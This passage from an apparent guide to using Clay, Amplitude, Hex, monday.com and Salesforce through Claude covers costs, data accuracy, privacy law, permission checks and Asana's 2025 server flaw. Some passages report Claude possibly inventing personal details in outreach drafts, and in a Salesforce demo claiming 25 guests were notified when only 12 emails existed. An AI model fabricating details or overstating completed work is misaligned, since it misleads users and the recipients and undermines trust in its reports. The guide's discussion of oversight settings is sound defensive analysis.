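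Clay sends the person's details to the first supplier. If that supplier returns an address that passes Clay's checks, the search stops. Otherwise Clay asks the second supplier, then the third, until one gives an acceptable answer or the list runs out. Clay's *The complete guide to waterfall enrichment* illustrates this with 100 people and five suppliers. Clay sends the details of all 100 people to the first supplier, 48 to the second, 14 to the third, seven to the fourth and one to the fifth.

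Putting the cheapest supplier first saves money, because the expensive ones handle only the few people the cheaper ones couldn't find. The order has less effect on how many addresses Clay finds, because Clay tries the remaining suppliers for anyone whose address is still missing.

Stopping early means that a wrong answer can end the search. In Clay's example, the search ends within the first four suppliers for 99 of the 100 people, but only 94 end up with a usable address. The search therefore seems to have accepted a bad address for about five people. A stricter check would reject more of these addresses, but it would also cost more and leave more people without an address. Clay recommends the strict setting for messages to strangers.

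People who work directly in Clay can reorder the suppliers or skip some, according to Clay's *Waterfalls*. The documented searches in Claude have no setting for this, so a company that wanted its own order would probably have to build it into a Function.

### What 50 contacts cost

Clay charges Data Credits for information from suppliers and Actions for fetching or sending that information. The prices below come from Clay's *Actions & Data Credits*, which assumes that Clay finds an email address for 90% of people.

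| Lookup | Data Credits each | Data Credits for 50 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Search for people or companies | 0 | 0 |
| LinkedIn profile | 0.5 | 25 |
| Work email address | 0.5 if found | 22.5, for 45 addresses |
| Check that an address works | 0 with some suppliers | 0 |
| **Total** | | **47.5** |

*Introducing Clay's new pricing* (Anand and Parekh, March 2026) lists Data Credits starting at $0.05 each. At that price, the 50 contacts would cost about $2.40 in Data Credits. They would also use about 140 Actions: 50 for the profiles, 45 for the addresses and 45 for the checks. Each Action costs less than a cent.

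The true cost may be somewhat higher. Clay's waterfall guide says customers pay only for the lookup that succeeds, but Clay's *Do unsuccessful searches consume Data Credits?* says that an empty result is free and that Clay charges for every address a supplier returns, even if it then fails the check. If the first address failed the check for ten of the manager's contacts and a second supplier charged the same, the list would cost another five credits.

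Phone numbers are the main uncertainty. Clay calls them expensive but does not give a single current price. An older Clay price list, apparently from before the March changes, listed mobile numbers at 2 to 25 credits each, depending on the supplier. A fully enriched record now typically costs 6 to 20 credits, so 50 would cost 300 to 1,000 credits, or $15 to $50 at the starting price.

Anyone who connects Clay to Claude for the first time gets 500 free credits. That is enough for ten lists like the manager's, but may not cover one list of fully enriched records. Clay's free plan also includes only 500 Actions a month, so a free user making several lists might run out of Actions before credits. Anand and Parekh list phone numbers as a feature of the Launch plan, which starts at $185 a month. It is unclear whether users can get phone numbers in Claude with the free credits alone.

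Using Clay through Claude costs nothing extra, but the cost of a prompt is harder to predict. Clay warns that a single question could trigger a search, an enrichment and a Function, each charged separately. The manager can avoid waste by asking only for names, trimming the table, and then requesting email addresses for the people who remain. In a company account, an administrator can also set a monthly credit limit for each person.

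That limit works only if staff connect to their employer's workspace. Someone who connects Clay to Claude before accepting their employer's invitation gets a personal workspace and does not appear on the administrator's list of users.

### How accurate the contact details are

The most detailed evidence comes from Clay, which has a commercial interest in showing that customers need several suppliers. In a test it dates to 2024, Clay compared 12 suppliers of email addresses using 1,075 people at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 719 at larger ones. It later added 3,000 people at large companies to look for particular kinds of mistakes.

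Clay gave an address full marks if the right person had replied from it. For other addresses, it used an AI model to check whether the name fitted, compared the domain with the company's website, and tested whether the address could receive mail. It deducted marks for wrong addresses because it considered a wrong address worse than no address.

Seven suppliers scored between 96% and 98% for smaller companies. These scores measure Clay's confidence, not the share of addresses that were correct. The supplier with the best coverage found addresses for 89% of people, so the manager would be missing about five or six addresses in a list of 50.

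Large companies were harder because they often have several domains and many employees with similar names. Some suppliers gave the same address to different people. Clay named Wiza the most accurate supplier for these companies, at 84.88%, but elsewhere in the same article it credited Hunter with 96%. The two statements cannot both be right if they refer to the same score, so the ranking is not a good basis for choosing a supplier.

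A 2025 test, also by Clay, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Hunter's addresses were the most accurate of the five suppliers shown, but it found addresses for barely half of the people. Findymail found them for about nine in ten, with accuracy two percentage points lower.

The manager can't rely on bounced emails to reveal wrong addresses, because some companies use "catch-all" domains, which accept mail for any name, even one that doesn't exist. Clay notes that a message to a bad address at such a domain may never bounce. The manager might then mistake silence for a lack of interest when nobody has seen the message.

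Clay's published tests cover email addresses, phone numbers and professional profiles, but not whether job titles are current. A title could easily be out of date if someone changed jobs without updating their profile. Claude uses titles and start dates to decide whom to include in a search, so an outdated title can also lead it to include the wrong people or leave out the right ones.

The tests don't cover Claude's drafts either. A draft sent to the right address can still contain errors. For example, if a company employs two people called Jane Smith, Claude could congratulate one on a talk the other gave. If the prompt asks for a reference to someone's public comments, Claude might also stretch a vague remark or make one up to comply. A generic email would avoid these errors but lose the main benefit of the research. The manager should ask Claude for the source of every personal detail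 and delete any that Claude can't support.

### Writing to people who never gave their details

The people on the manager's list did not give the firm their addresses, and most have probably never heard of it. European and American law treat this differently.

In the European Union, a named person's work email address is personal data. When an organisation gets such data from someone other than that person, Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to tell the person who it is, why it is using the data and where the data came from. It must do so within a month, or in its first message if it contacts the person sooner. There are exceptions, for example where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

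This makes a large list a legal risk as well as an expense. If the manager enriched 50 European contacts and wrote to only 20, the firm might still have to inform the other 30. National laws based on a separate EU directive can also require consent before the firm sends a marketing email, and their rules for work addresses vary.

The main US law on marketing email, the CAN-SPAM Act, does not require prior consent. The sender must use an honest subject line and sender name, make clear that the message is an advertisement, include a postal address, and explain how to opt out. After someone opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop. The Federal Trade Commission says the Act makes no exception for email between businesses.

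Clay describes itself as a "data processor". Under the GDPR, a processor handles personal data on behalf of a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use it. For the launch emails, the example firm would be the controller, so it would have to inform the recipients. Clay's *Data Processing Agreement (DPA)* covers the GDPR and California's privacy law, but it defines customer data as data Clay processes on the customer's behalf. That definition does not settle Clay's duties for contact details it holds before a customer asks for them.

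Clay argues that better research reduces spam by letting companies send fewer, more relevant emails, and warns that senders of generic ones risk being banned. The advice is sensible, but a well-researched email still needs an opt-out. Neither Clay's guide to using the app in Claude nor its sample prompts mention opt-outs, postal addresses or telling people where their details came from.

The manager therefore has to ask Claude to include these in each draft. The firm also needs its own list of people who have opted out, because a later search in Clay could return their names again.

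## Amplitude, Hex and monday.com: charts, data questions and work boards

Once the example firm has launched its coffee subscription, the manager can use Amplitude to see whether website visitors go on to buy. The manager can also use Hex to answer questions about orders and payments, and monday.com to track the work for each new customer.

### Amplitude: changing a chart without a new prompt

Amplitude records what people do on a website or in an app. A company's developers choose which actions to record, such as opening a page, creating an account or paying. Amplitude calls these actions events, and product teams chart them to see where people give up.

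Amplitude suggests prompts such as "Show signup conversion by traffic source this month." Claude first calls `query_amplitude_data`, which calculates the figures, then `render_amplitude_chart`, which draws them in the conversation. According to Speakeasy, the second tool also returns a link for editing the chart in Amplitude.

Suppose the manager asks how many visitors bought a subscription in launch week, 2–8 March. The answer is a funnel, a chart of how many people reach each step:

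| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of all visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Signed up for an account | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Bought a subscription | 50 | 25% | 5% |

Multiplying the two step rates gives the overall rate, 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. If Claude reports "a conversion rate of 25%", the manager should check which group the rate refers to, because 25% of account holders bought a subscription but only 5% of visitors did.

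Anthropic said at launch that users could "adjust parameters interactively", without typing another request. It did not list the parameters, but the obvious ones are the dates, the groups and the measure. If Claude lacks one of these controls, the manager can follow the link and change the setting in Amplitude.

Grouping the visitors by where they came from might give this:

| Source | Visitors | Sign-ups | Purchases | Share of visitors who bought |
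|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 400 | 120 | 36 | 9% |
| Social media adverts | 600 | 80 | 14 | 2.3% |

The totals are the same, but the manager now has a reason to question the spending on adverts. Extending the dates to 15 March would show whether the 5% rate lasted beyond launch week. Changing the measure from people to visits would lower the rate, because some people visit more than once. If the 1,000 people made 1,600 visits, the 50 purchases would be 3.1% of visits.

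Claude's written summary would still describe the original chart. The app may not have passed the new dates and grouping to Claude, so a follow-up question should include them.

It is unclear when these charts began working in Claude. Anthropic listed them on 26 January, but Lee (2026), in *Even More External MCP Tools, Agent Skills, and the MCP App!!*, announced them for Amplitude on 25 March, as a replacement for "raw query results". The note covers several new features and may have been late. If it was not, some users got numbers instead of charts for the first two months.

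The chart can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Amplitude warns that when Claude queries a chart from a dashboard, it may use the chart's default settings instead of the dashboard's saved filters. If the manager's dashboard covers only visitors from Boston, Claude's figures might cover everyone. AI applications may also cut off large charts.

Companies can reduce mistakes about terms by defining them in Amplitude's "AI Context", which Claude can read at the start of a session. The definitions need to be in the text box, because Claude gets only titles and matching snippets from uploaded files.

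Explaining a change is harder than charting it. In Amplitude's sample conversation, weekly users fall by 12% on a Tuesday. The assistant finds that developers changed a setting on Monday evening and concludes that this "likely caused the drop". The timing is a good reason to investigate, but a fault in recording the data could produce the same drop. The user then sensibly asks for session replays, which show what individual visitors did.

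Amplitude later acknowledged that giving an assistant tools did not ensure it used them well, and that open-ended requests "could go off the rails". In spring 2026 it released a plugin with more than 25 skills, including instructions for analysing charts and experiments.

Claude can also edit charts and create dashboards in Amplitude, using tools that Amplitude added on 9 January, shortly before the Claude launch (Amplitude, 2026). It can now delete events as well, which stops Amplitude from recording them. The user can restore a deleted event if Amplitude had already recorded data for it, but purchases made in the meantime would presumably be missing from the funnel. Amplitude therefore requires two tool calls to delete an event. The first only lists what would be deleted, and Claude has to ask the user before making the second.

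### Hex: from a question to a query and its sources

Data analysts use Hex to query a company's databases, which might hold orders, payments and customer records. They write queries and code in notebooks, which Hex calls projects. Colleagues who would rather ask questions in ordinary words can use Hex's AI agent, and each conversation with it is called a Thread.

When a Claude user asks a data question, Claude starts a Thread and passes the question to Hex's agent. The agent chooses a database the user has access to, finds the relevant tables, and writes a query in SQL, the usual database language. Hex says a Thread typically takes several minutes. Meanwhile, a panel in the chat shows the agent's steps. Any charts and tables then appear in a carousel, and Claude summarises the findings and links to the Thread.

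Suppose the manager asks in early June how many active customers the firm has had each month since the launch. The agent might write:

```sql
SELECT DATE_TRUNC('month', login_date) AS month,
       COUNT(DISTINCT account_id) AS active_customers
FROM logins
WHERE login_date >= '2026-03-01'
  AND login_date < '2026-06-01'
GROUP BY month
ORDER BY month;
```

The calculation uses the March to May rows of the firm's login table and counts each account once a month, however often its owner logged in. It gives 240 accounts for March, 270 for April and 300 for May. Hex draws these totals as a bar chart, and Claude reports steady growth.

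Anthropic said in January that Hex's answers would come with citations. Hex says users click on the agent's steps to see which tables it used and to check the SQL. The manager can therefore confirm that the figures come from `logins`, the dates are right and the query doesn't count anyone twice.

All of that is correct, and the answer is still wrong if the manager meant paying customers. Many people who log in have never bought anything, while some subscribers never log in because their coffee arrives anyway. A query on the payments table might give a very different picture:

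| Month | Accounts that logged in | Customers who paid |
|---|---|---|
| March | 240 | 110 |
| April | 270 | 100 |
| May | 300 | 90 |

The number of paying customers is falling while logins rise. If a subscription costs $100 a month, the firm took in $9,000 in May, but multiplying the price by Claude's figure gives $30,000.

An analyst would probably notice that the cited table records logins, not payments. A manager who doesn't read SQL may see only that the answer has a source, and trust it more. It would be better to ask Claude in plain words who counts as an active customer, or to put the definition in the question.

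A company can also store agreed definitions in a semantic model, which the agent can use instead of guessing. Since May 2026, the agent has been able to consult other connected tools, starting with Notion and the project tracker Linear, according to Hex (2026). It might find the company's definition in a planning document, which could be out of date.

Citations do not show which records are missing from the database. If the firm keeps its telephone orders in a spreadsheet, even the payments query will leave them out. The manager cannot fix this by attaching the spreadsheet in Claude, because the connector does not pass files to Hex. One of Hex's sample questions is how a company's web pages perform against "industry benchmarks", which its own database is unlikely to contain, so the user would need to ask where the benchmark came from.

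Hex's charts appear to be less adjustable than Amplitude's. Users can hover over a chart for exact values and copy the data, but to break down a result by sales channel, as in Hex's example, they have to ask a follow-up question. Claude cannot send that question until the first analysis has finished.

The panels and charts expire after 24 hours, so the manager should keep the link to the Thread. The manager can also use it to get a second opinion, because Hex says the firm's data team can turn a Thread into a notebook and inspect its logic.

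People with editing rights in Hex can have Claude itself build and run a notebook. Its edits go straight into the draft that colleagues see, but the published version doesn't change until someone publishes the draft. Hex warns that after changing a query, an assistant may read the result of an earlier run. If an analyst replaces `logins` with the payments table and May's figure is still 300, Claude may be reporting the old result.

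The connector is still in beta. It requires a Hex Team or Enterprise plan and at least the Explorer role, which lets people ask questions but not edit projects.

### monday.com: creating and assigning work

monday.com does much the same job as Asana. Its basic unit is the board, a table in which each row is an item, such as a task or a customer. Columns hold details such as the item's status, owner and due date.

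The example firm might use a board to organise its first deliveries. The tools below come from *monday MCP available tools*.

| Job | What the manager could ask | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Create a board | "Create a board called First Deliveries" | `create_board` |
| Add an item | "Add Northside Software, with delivery due on Friday" | `create_item` |
| Update or assign an item | "Mark Northside as done" or "Assign Northside to Priya" | `change_item_column_values` |
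| Get suggestions for owners | "Who should handle the new deliveries?" | `show-assign` |
| See progress | "How many deliveries have we finished?" | `show-battery` |

The last two tools display something in the chat. Two others show a board as an interactive table and draw pie or bar charts. If the firm had finished 30 of its 50 deliveries, the "battery" would be 60% full. monday.com does not explain how it chooses owners, so the manager should check that the suggested person has time.

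Claude can also add comments, notify colleagues, and create documents, forms and dashboards. In *How to use the monday MCP with Claude*, Noori suggests pasting in meeting notes and asking Claude to create an item for each action, assigned to the owner named in the notes. Noori also suggests a prompt for reassigning all of one person's items on a board to a colleague. This would be useful when someone goes on leave, but Claude could also reassign items that the person had already finished.

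Noori writes that Claude shows users each change before making it. None of monday.com's four display tools shows a draft of a new item, so this is probably Claude's ordinary request for approval before a tool call, perhaps with a description of what it plans to do. If a due date were wrong, the manager would probably have to reject the call and explain the mistake, whereas Asana's preview lets users correct the draft directly.

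monday.com's developer guide, *Connect Claude for Desktop to monday.com MCP*, promises that Claude "won't take any action without your permission". It then describes how the user authorises access to the account, which is different from approving each change.

monday.com therefore seems to have avoided the dispute over compulsory previews that Asana had with its users, but not the underlying problem. `create_item` adds one item or subitem at a time, so entering 50 deliveries could mean approving 50 calls. A manager who chose "always allow" to save time would also give up the check on later requests.

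Permanently allowing `all_monday_api` is riskier because the tool can run any operation in monday.com's programming interface, not just add deliveries. Whatever the settings, monday.com's activity log records what changed, when, and through whose connection, so the manager can at least trace a mistake.

The app's current status is slightly unclear. Anthropic's help page doesn't list it, though Cornelißen reports that it was part of the November upgrade. Anthropic's *monday.com*, the connector's directory page, still offers the app and lists 24 tools, but none of the four display tools.

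The connector is still available, and the upgrade should let users open monday.com beside the chat. It is less clear whether the January displays are still available in Claude. monday.com still lists them but notes that some work only in certain AI applications, so the company may have dropped them from Claude, or Anthropic's pages may be incomplete.

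## Salesforce: the integration announced as coming soon

Salesforce is best known for the database that sales teams use to keep track of their customers. In January, Anthropic listed the Salesforce integration below the nine launch apps as "coming soon" and promised to "bring enterprise context to Claude with Agentforce 360". Anthropic gave no date or list of functions for it, but named at least a few tasks for each launch app. Salesforce also owns Slack, which was one of the launch apps.

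Salesforce's own announcement (2026), dated 2 February, gave slightly more detail. It said Claude users would "soon" be able to trigger actions in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, so a team could explore an idea in Claude and then act on it in Salesforce. On 26 January, The AI Economy's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026) had reported that Salesforce "is introducing" the connection, which made it sound closer to release than it was.

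### What Salesforce stores and what Agentforce does

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management system, or CRM. An account in it is usually a company, and a contact is a person who works there. An opportunity is a possible deal, with an amount, an expected closing date and a stage showing how far it has progressed. A case is a customer's request for help. Salespeople call their open opportunities the pipeline.

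Suppose the example firm keeps its coffee customers in Salesforce. Northside Software is an account, its office manager is a contact, its subscription renewal is an opportunity, and its complaint about a late delivery is a case. Claude could not find most of this information on the public web. Records like these are probably what Anthropic meant by "enterprise context".

Agentforce 360 lets companies build AI agents that work with these records. According to TechBriefly's *Salesforce unveils Agentforce 360 with new AI agent tools* (2025), Salesforce announced it in October 2025 with a way to give agents "if/then" rules. For example, the firm could tell an agent to answer questions about late deliveries but pass refund requests to the manager.

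### Claude inside Salesforce

The AI Economy dates the partnership between Salesforce and Anthropic to 2024. Much of it concerns the use of Claude inside Salesforce's products. Salesforce's *FY26 Q3 Highlights* reports that by autumn 2025 the companies had agreed to bring Claude models into Agentforce 360 for customers in regulated industries. Salesforce gives the example of RBC Wealth Management, which uses Claude to prepare for meetings and summarise clients' affairs.

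On 26 August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced a larger partnership called Claudeforce. Claude now powers several Agentforce products and is the default model for Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, according to Salesforce (2026). Anthropic uses Salesforce as its preferred CRM, and Salesforce plans to give Claude to all its developers and office staff, so neither company is a neutral judge of the other's product.

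The integration promised in January would let people use their Salesforce records inside Claude. This differs from using Claude inside Salesforce, where a financial adviser, for example, can ask for a client summary and a Claude model writes it there. The adviser may never need to open the Claude app.

Salesforce says that when Claude is used inside Salesforce, it runs within Salesforce's "trust boundary", meaning that customer data stays on systems Salesforce manages. But when someone uses the Claude app to ask about a Salesforce account, the record has to be sent to Claude.

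### What arrived, and when

Claude users could connect to Salesforce well before a finished product existed for them. Nuñez (2026), in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, traces the work to March 2026, when Salesforce released Headless 360, which gives AI agents ways to use Salesforce without its user interface. The next month, Salesforce made its hosted MCP servers generally available.

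*Connect Claude with Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers* (Ozil, 2026) describes the early setup, in which an administrator has to switch on each server, register Claude as an outside application, and copy the server's address and a key into Claude.

| Route into Claude | Available | Who can use it | What Claude gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted MCP servers, connected by hand | Since April 2026 | Companies whose administrator sets up the link | Tools to read and change records, plus any the company builds |
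| Salesforce connector in Anthropic's directory | In beta, using a server that opened in July 2026 | Companies that activate the server | Four general-purpose tools |
| Salesforce in Claude, a plugin | Pilot from 26 August, wider beta from 15 September 2026 | Paid Claude plans at organisations Salesforce approves | 37 sales skills as well as the connection |

The plugin is the main product, and it reached customers almost eight months after the January announcement. Salesforce had promised an "open beta" for September, but Anthropic says that organisations have to sign up and Salesforce has to approve them. The plugin was still in beta on 10 November.

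Nuñez reports that Salesforce charges customers for this kind of access based on their edition and use, and that Anthropic bills them separately for Claude.

### How a plugin differs from a connector

A plugin can package a connector with skills, which are written instructions like those Figma and Canva provide. According to Salesforce's *Headless Development with Skills and a Claude Code Plugin* (2026), each skill is a folder that contains a text file with a name, a description and the instructions, and sometimes also contains templates or scripts.

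With only the connector, Claude can fetch the firm's open opportunities, but it has to work out which ones are in trouble. A skill for reviewing deals might include instructions to look for closing dates that have passed and customers nobody has called for a month. When a salesperson makes a request, Claude checks whether one of its skills fits and, if so, reads the instructions before calling Salesforce's MCP server.

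Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, told Nuñez that customers had struggled to connect the servers because ordinary office workers don't know what an MCP server is. Anthropic's employees were already using Salesforce almost entirely through Claude, with their own skills and servers, and the two companies turned that setup into a product. An administrator now connects the plugin once for the whole team.

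The underlying technology changed less than the packaging. *Claudeforce Explained*, an Apex Hours guide for Salesforce administrators, says readers who have already set up a hosted server will recognise about 70% of it.

Stokes also said that reviewing a morning's opportunities takes "like 10,000 clicks" in Salesforce and that Claude can do it in about 30 seconds. At one click a second, 10,000 clicks would take nearly three hours, so the comparison is a sales pitch. Claude could still plausibly save time on work that is mostly opening and reading records.

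### Does the plugin match the promise?

The plugin lets Claude read and change a company's sales records, which is the most useful part of what was promised. Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude* says Claude updates Salesforce once the salesperson approves. Salesforce says customers can control how much Claude does by itself, so some changes may not need approval.

The interface differs from those of the January apps. Asana supplies the board that users see in Claude, while Salesforce describes a dashboard of accounts and deals in "interactive views Claude generates". This is more flexible, since a salesperson could ask to see large deals next to the same customers' complaints. But two colleagues may get different layouts, and a figure may be missing only because Claude left it out.

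There is no good evidence that users can open Salesforce's own screens in Claude. When Anthropic announced embedded apps in November, it listed Salesforce separately, among the plugins with built-in skills. It also said that Claude Data, its new dashboard tool, can connect to Salesforce and use definitions certified by a company's data team. That could prevent the kind of confusion over "active customers" described for Hex, but Claude Data is also Anthropic's interface rather than Salesforce's.

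Nuñez's headline also overstates the scope with the phrase "entire CRM", because the first release is for sales teams. Forrester's *Claudeforce the AI Interface Salesforce Never Built* describes it as a link to Sales Cloud, Salesforce's product for those teams, with other products promised for later.

The clearest departure from the January plan is the role of Agentforce. Salesforce had said Agentforce would carry out the actions users requested in Claude, but its *Claudeforce* describes a plugin that works through Headless 360 and an MCP connection. Ozil had presented the hosted servers as a way for companies to work with their data without being limited to Agentforce.

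A company can get something close to the promised actions by letting Claude run its existing Salesforce automations. In Ozil's demonstration, which shows no Agentforce agent, the manager of a fictional resort has to cancel the next morning's water sports because of jellyfish. Claude finds 12 bookings, shows them to the manager, waits for confirmation and runs the resort's cancellation process for each one. It then reports that all 25 guests "have been notified", although its table has only 12 email addresses, one for each booking.

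It is unclear whether an Agentforce app for Claude is still coming. Anthropic's edited launch post still lists Salesforce as "coming soon". The line may refer to an unreleased app, or Anthropic may have forgotten to change it.

### Preparing for a customer call

Suppose Salesforce has accepted the example firm into the beta. In early December, the manager has a call with Northside Software about renewing its $100-a-month subscription. The plugin has a `call-prep` skill for this.

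The manager could adapt a prompt from *Salesforce*, Anthropic's directory page for the connector, and ask for a briefing on Northside's recent activity, open opportunities and key contacts. That prompt doesn't cover support cases, for which Anthropic suggests a separate one. The manager should use both, because proposing a renewal without knowing that the last delivery was late would be awkward.

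| Record | What Claude might read | What the manager could ask Claude to change |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Northside Software, Boston, 80 employees | The number of employees |
| Contact | Dana Reed, office manager | Dana's details, or a new contact |
| Activity | A call on 12 October about changing the coffee | Add a record of the new call |
| Opportunity | Renewal for a year, $1,200, closing on 31 December | The amount, closing date or stage |
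| Case | Late delivery on 16 November, still open | The status of the complaint |

Claude would presumably show the briefing as text, perhaps with a table or chart, though neither company describes a fixed layout. Claude can also draw on Slack and other connected services, so it might find an email in which Northside asked for a discount.

Ozil's demonstration is a good reason to check Claude's answers, even though Salesforce argues that access to a company's records makes them reliable instead of "'probably' right". Claude retrieves five days of bookings and adds up the revenue correctly, but then says the last day was about 18% below the average of the other days. The last day brought in $106,410 and the other four averaged about $136,158, so the gap was about 22%. Claude seems to have compared the last day with the average of all five.

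The records can also be out of date. If Dana left in November and nobody updated the contact, Claude could prepare the manager for a conversation with someone who no longer works there. The plugin's `sfdc-hygiene-check` skill, judging by its name, looks for records that need tidying.

On the call, Northside agrees to renew for a year at $90 a month. The manager asks Claude to log the call and change the opportunity from $1,200 to $1,080. Salesforce doesn't say exactly which server the plugin uses, but the steps are probably close to those in Salesforce's *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)*, the documentation for the directory connector:

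1. Claude describes the job to a tool called Discover, which searches Salesforce's available operations and returns the likeliest ones.
2. Claude uses Describe to find out what information the chosen operation needs.
3. Claude uses Dispatch to make the change. A separate read-only version can only fetch information.

According to Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026), the company chose this design to avoid the problem Asana had with too many tools. The drawback, as with monday.com's `all_monday_api`, is that one permanent approval covers very different jobs. Dispatch can log a call, but it can also delete records or deactivate a colleague's account if the user has the right Salesforce permissions.

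Salesforce says it routes the plugin's actions through its own system so that the firm's business rules still apply. If the firm requires a director to approve discounts above 5%, Salesforce should enforce that rule for Northside's 10% discount, just as it would if the manager had typed in the new price.

There may be no such rule for the opportunity's stage. Northside has agreed by phone but has not signed. If the manager tells Claude that "Northside is renewing", Claude might propose marking the deal as won, and the sales forecast would include $1,080 that the firm could still lose. The manager should approve the new amount but leave the stage alone until Northside signs.

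## Permissions, confirmations and data risks

Before Claude can change anything in an outside service, its request must pass up to four checks. The service limits what the user can see and do there. The authorisation the user gave when connecting the account limits what Claude can ask for. In a company, an administrator decides which tools to leave on. Finally, the user may have to confirm the action in the chat.

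### One Slack message and four checks

Suppose the manager of the example firm asks Claude to announce Northside's renewal in a private Slack channel called "sales".

| Check | Who controls it | What the message needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in Slack | Whoever runs the workspace and the channel | The manager is a member of "sales" and can post there |
| Authorisation | The manager, and any Slack administrator who has to approve the Claude app | A permission called `chat:write` |
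| Tools left on | The owner of the firm's Claude account | The sending tool is not set to "Blocked" |
| Confirmation | The manager | The manager approves the message |

If any of the four is missing, Slack either never gets the message or rejects it. The first check applies because, according to Anthropic, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service. The exception is a custom connector that a company sets up with one shared login. Everyone who uses it has that login's access, so a trainee might be able to read the director's files.

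People with individual Claude plans can switch off particular tools themselves, but they have no owner to do it for them.

If the manager chooses to always allow the sending tool, the fourth check disappears and the other three remain. Claude still can't post in a channel that is closed to the manager. But the approval covers the tool, not just messages to "sales", and Slack says the tool can send to any type of conversation. Claude could later post to the whole firm or message a colleague privately without asking. The "formatted preview" that Anthropic advertised in January helps only when Claude opens it, and a direct call to the sending tool presumably doesn't open it.

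On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can prevent this by setting the tool to "Needs approval" for everyone, which individual users can't override.

### Slack's scopes and Asana's single authorisation

Slack grants access through scopes, each of which permits one kind of operation. Sending a message requires `chat:write`. Reading channels and threads requires a different scope for each type of conversation, and so does searching. Viewing a colleague's email address requires a separate scope from viewing the rest of their profile.

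An app that only summarises public channels doesn't need permission to post or to read direct messages. Without permission to post, Slack will block any post the app attempts, even if its developer makes a mistake or someone steals the token that proves its authorisation.

Slack's scopes are fairly coarse, though. Sending a message now and scheduling one for later both use `chat:write`, so a firm that wants to allow only immediate sending has to block the scheduling tool in Claude. An assistant that offers most of Slack's tools would also have to request nearly all the scopes, so they would do little to restrict it.

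Asana's MCP server has no scopes. According to Asana, connecting Claude requests access to every available tool. Someone who wants only a list of overdue tasks therefore also authorises Claude to delete tasks. Asana's developer guide says the authorisation also covers any tools added later, so people who connected early in V2 should be able to use the tools added since without authorising again.

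Asana does limit the authorisation in other ways. Claude can't reach projects that the user can't open, and each connection covers one workspace. The token works only with the MCP server, so a stolen token wouldn't work with Asana's regular API. It expires after an hour, although the connected app can renew it without asking the user again.

These limits protect less when the user has broad access. A manager who can edit everything in the workspace exposes all of it, whereas a designer who can open three projects exposes only those. Managers are also the people most likely to want Claude to run their projects. Asana records Claude's actions under the user's name, so colleagues can't tell from the name alone whether the manager or Claude deleted a task.

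A company can make the Slack or Asana connector read-only by blocking its write tools in Claude. If someone gets those settings wrong, Slack still blocks any write action for which the connector lacks the required scope, or permission. Asana has no equivalent safeguard, but it says customers on its Enterprise+ plan can block an AI application from connecting at all.

### What administrators can restrict

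Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can set each tool, or a whole category such as write tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". On Enterprise plans, they can also give groups different permissions. Anthropic says Claude applies whichever is stricter, the group's permissions or the company-wide settings. Owners who test the group limits with their own accounts may get a misleading result, because those limits apply only to members with custom roles.

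Anthropic's course for administrators suggests that most organisations start with read-only access. They can add write access once a group has shown a need for it and the person responsible for data risks has agreed. The course's fictional company, Pluto, lets every group read its file store and wiki, but only its engineers can write to the system where they track their work.

This is good advice, though it gives up much of what was new in January. With read-only access, Claude can summarise a Slack thread but not post the reply, and find an Asana task but not mark it finished. The example firm might reasonably let everyone read Slack and Box, and let only its two salespeople change Salesforce records. It is better to start with too little access than too much because, as the course warns, removing access later breaks routines people have built on it.

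Enterprise owners can also stop staff from connecting work accounts to Claude accounts outside the company. Without this restriction, an employee might connect the firm's Slack to a personal Claude account, where the firm's tool settings would not apply. The firm's Slack administrators could still refuse to approve the app.

### What Anthropic's security measures cover

Anthropic describes several protections for the interfaces that connectors display in a chat.

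| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| In-chat views run in isolated frames | An app reading the rest of the Claude page, including other conversations | An app misusing what the user enters in it, or showing false information |
| Apps declare the outside domains they need | A page sending data to an undeclared address | Misuse by a declared domain or by the app's own server |
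| Messages between the interface and Claude are auditable | Uncertainty afterwards about what the app asked Claude to do | The action itself |
| In-chat views don't support purchases | A mistaken click buying something | Charges for ordinary use of the service |
| Developers are responsible for the content shown | Confusion about who should correct a faulty chart | The fault |

The domain rule restricts only the page in the frame. Clay's page can contact only the addresses Clay has declared, but Clay's server can still pass a person's details to its data suppliers, since that is how the service works. The ban on purchases also would not stop Claude from spending the firm's Clay credits on 50 phone numbers.

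Anthropic also says Claude "can review HTML content before rendering" an interface. The help page doesn't explain how often Claude does this or what would make it reject a page. It also doesn't say who keeps the auditable messages or for how long.

The statements about frames and purchases refer specifically to "in-chat views". Since November, some connectors have also been able to open a service's whole website inside Claude. It is unclear whether the same restrictions apply there, so an "Upgrade" button on an embedded website might be able to spend money.

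### The flaw in Asana's first server

None of these measures would have helped with a flaw that Asana found in 2025, because it was in Asana's own server.

Asana released that server, V1, on 1 May 2025. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), it apparently contained a bug from the start that could have let users see information from other organisations' Asana accounts. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified customers on 16 June. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security newsletter, reports that the server stayed offline until 17 June.

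The bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. The information at risk included project details, discussions and uploaded files. Less than 1% of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, but this percentage understates the problem because the server was new and optional. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the bug may have affected all of the server's users.

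SANS attributes the flaw to incomplete enforcement of access controls. A person allowed to see tasks in their own company might also have been able to see tasks in another. The first of the four checks failed, and the other three could not make up for it. A user would have had no reason to refuse permission for a harmless question like "Which tasks are overdue?"

The flaw left other companies' data open to view for almost five weeks. Asana said it was not the result of a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, so TechRadar's statement that the server "was leaking data for a month" is too strong.

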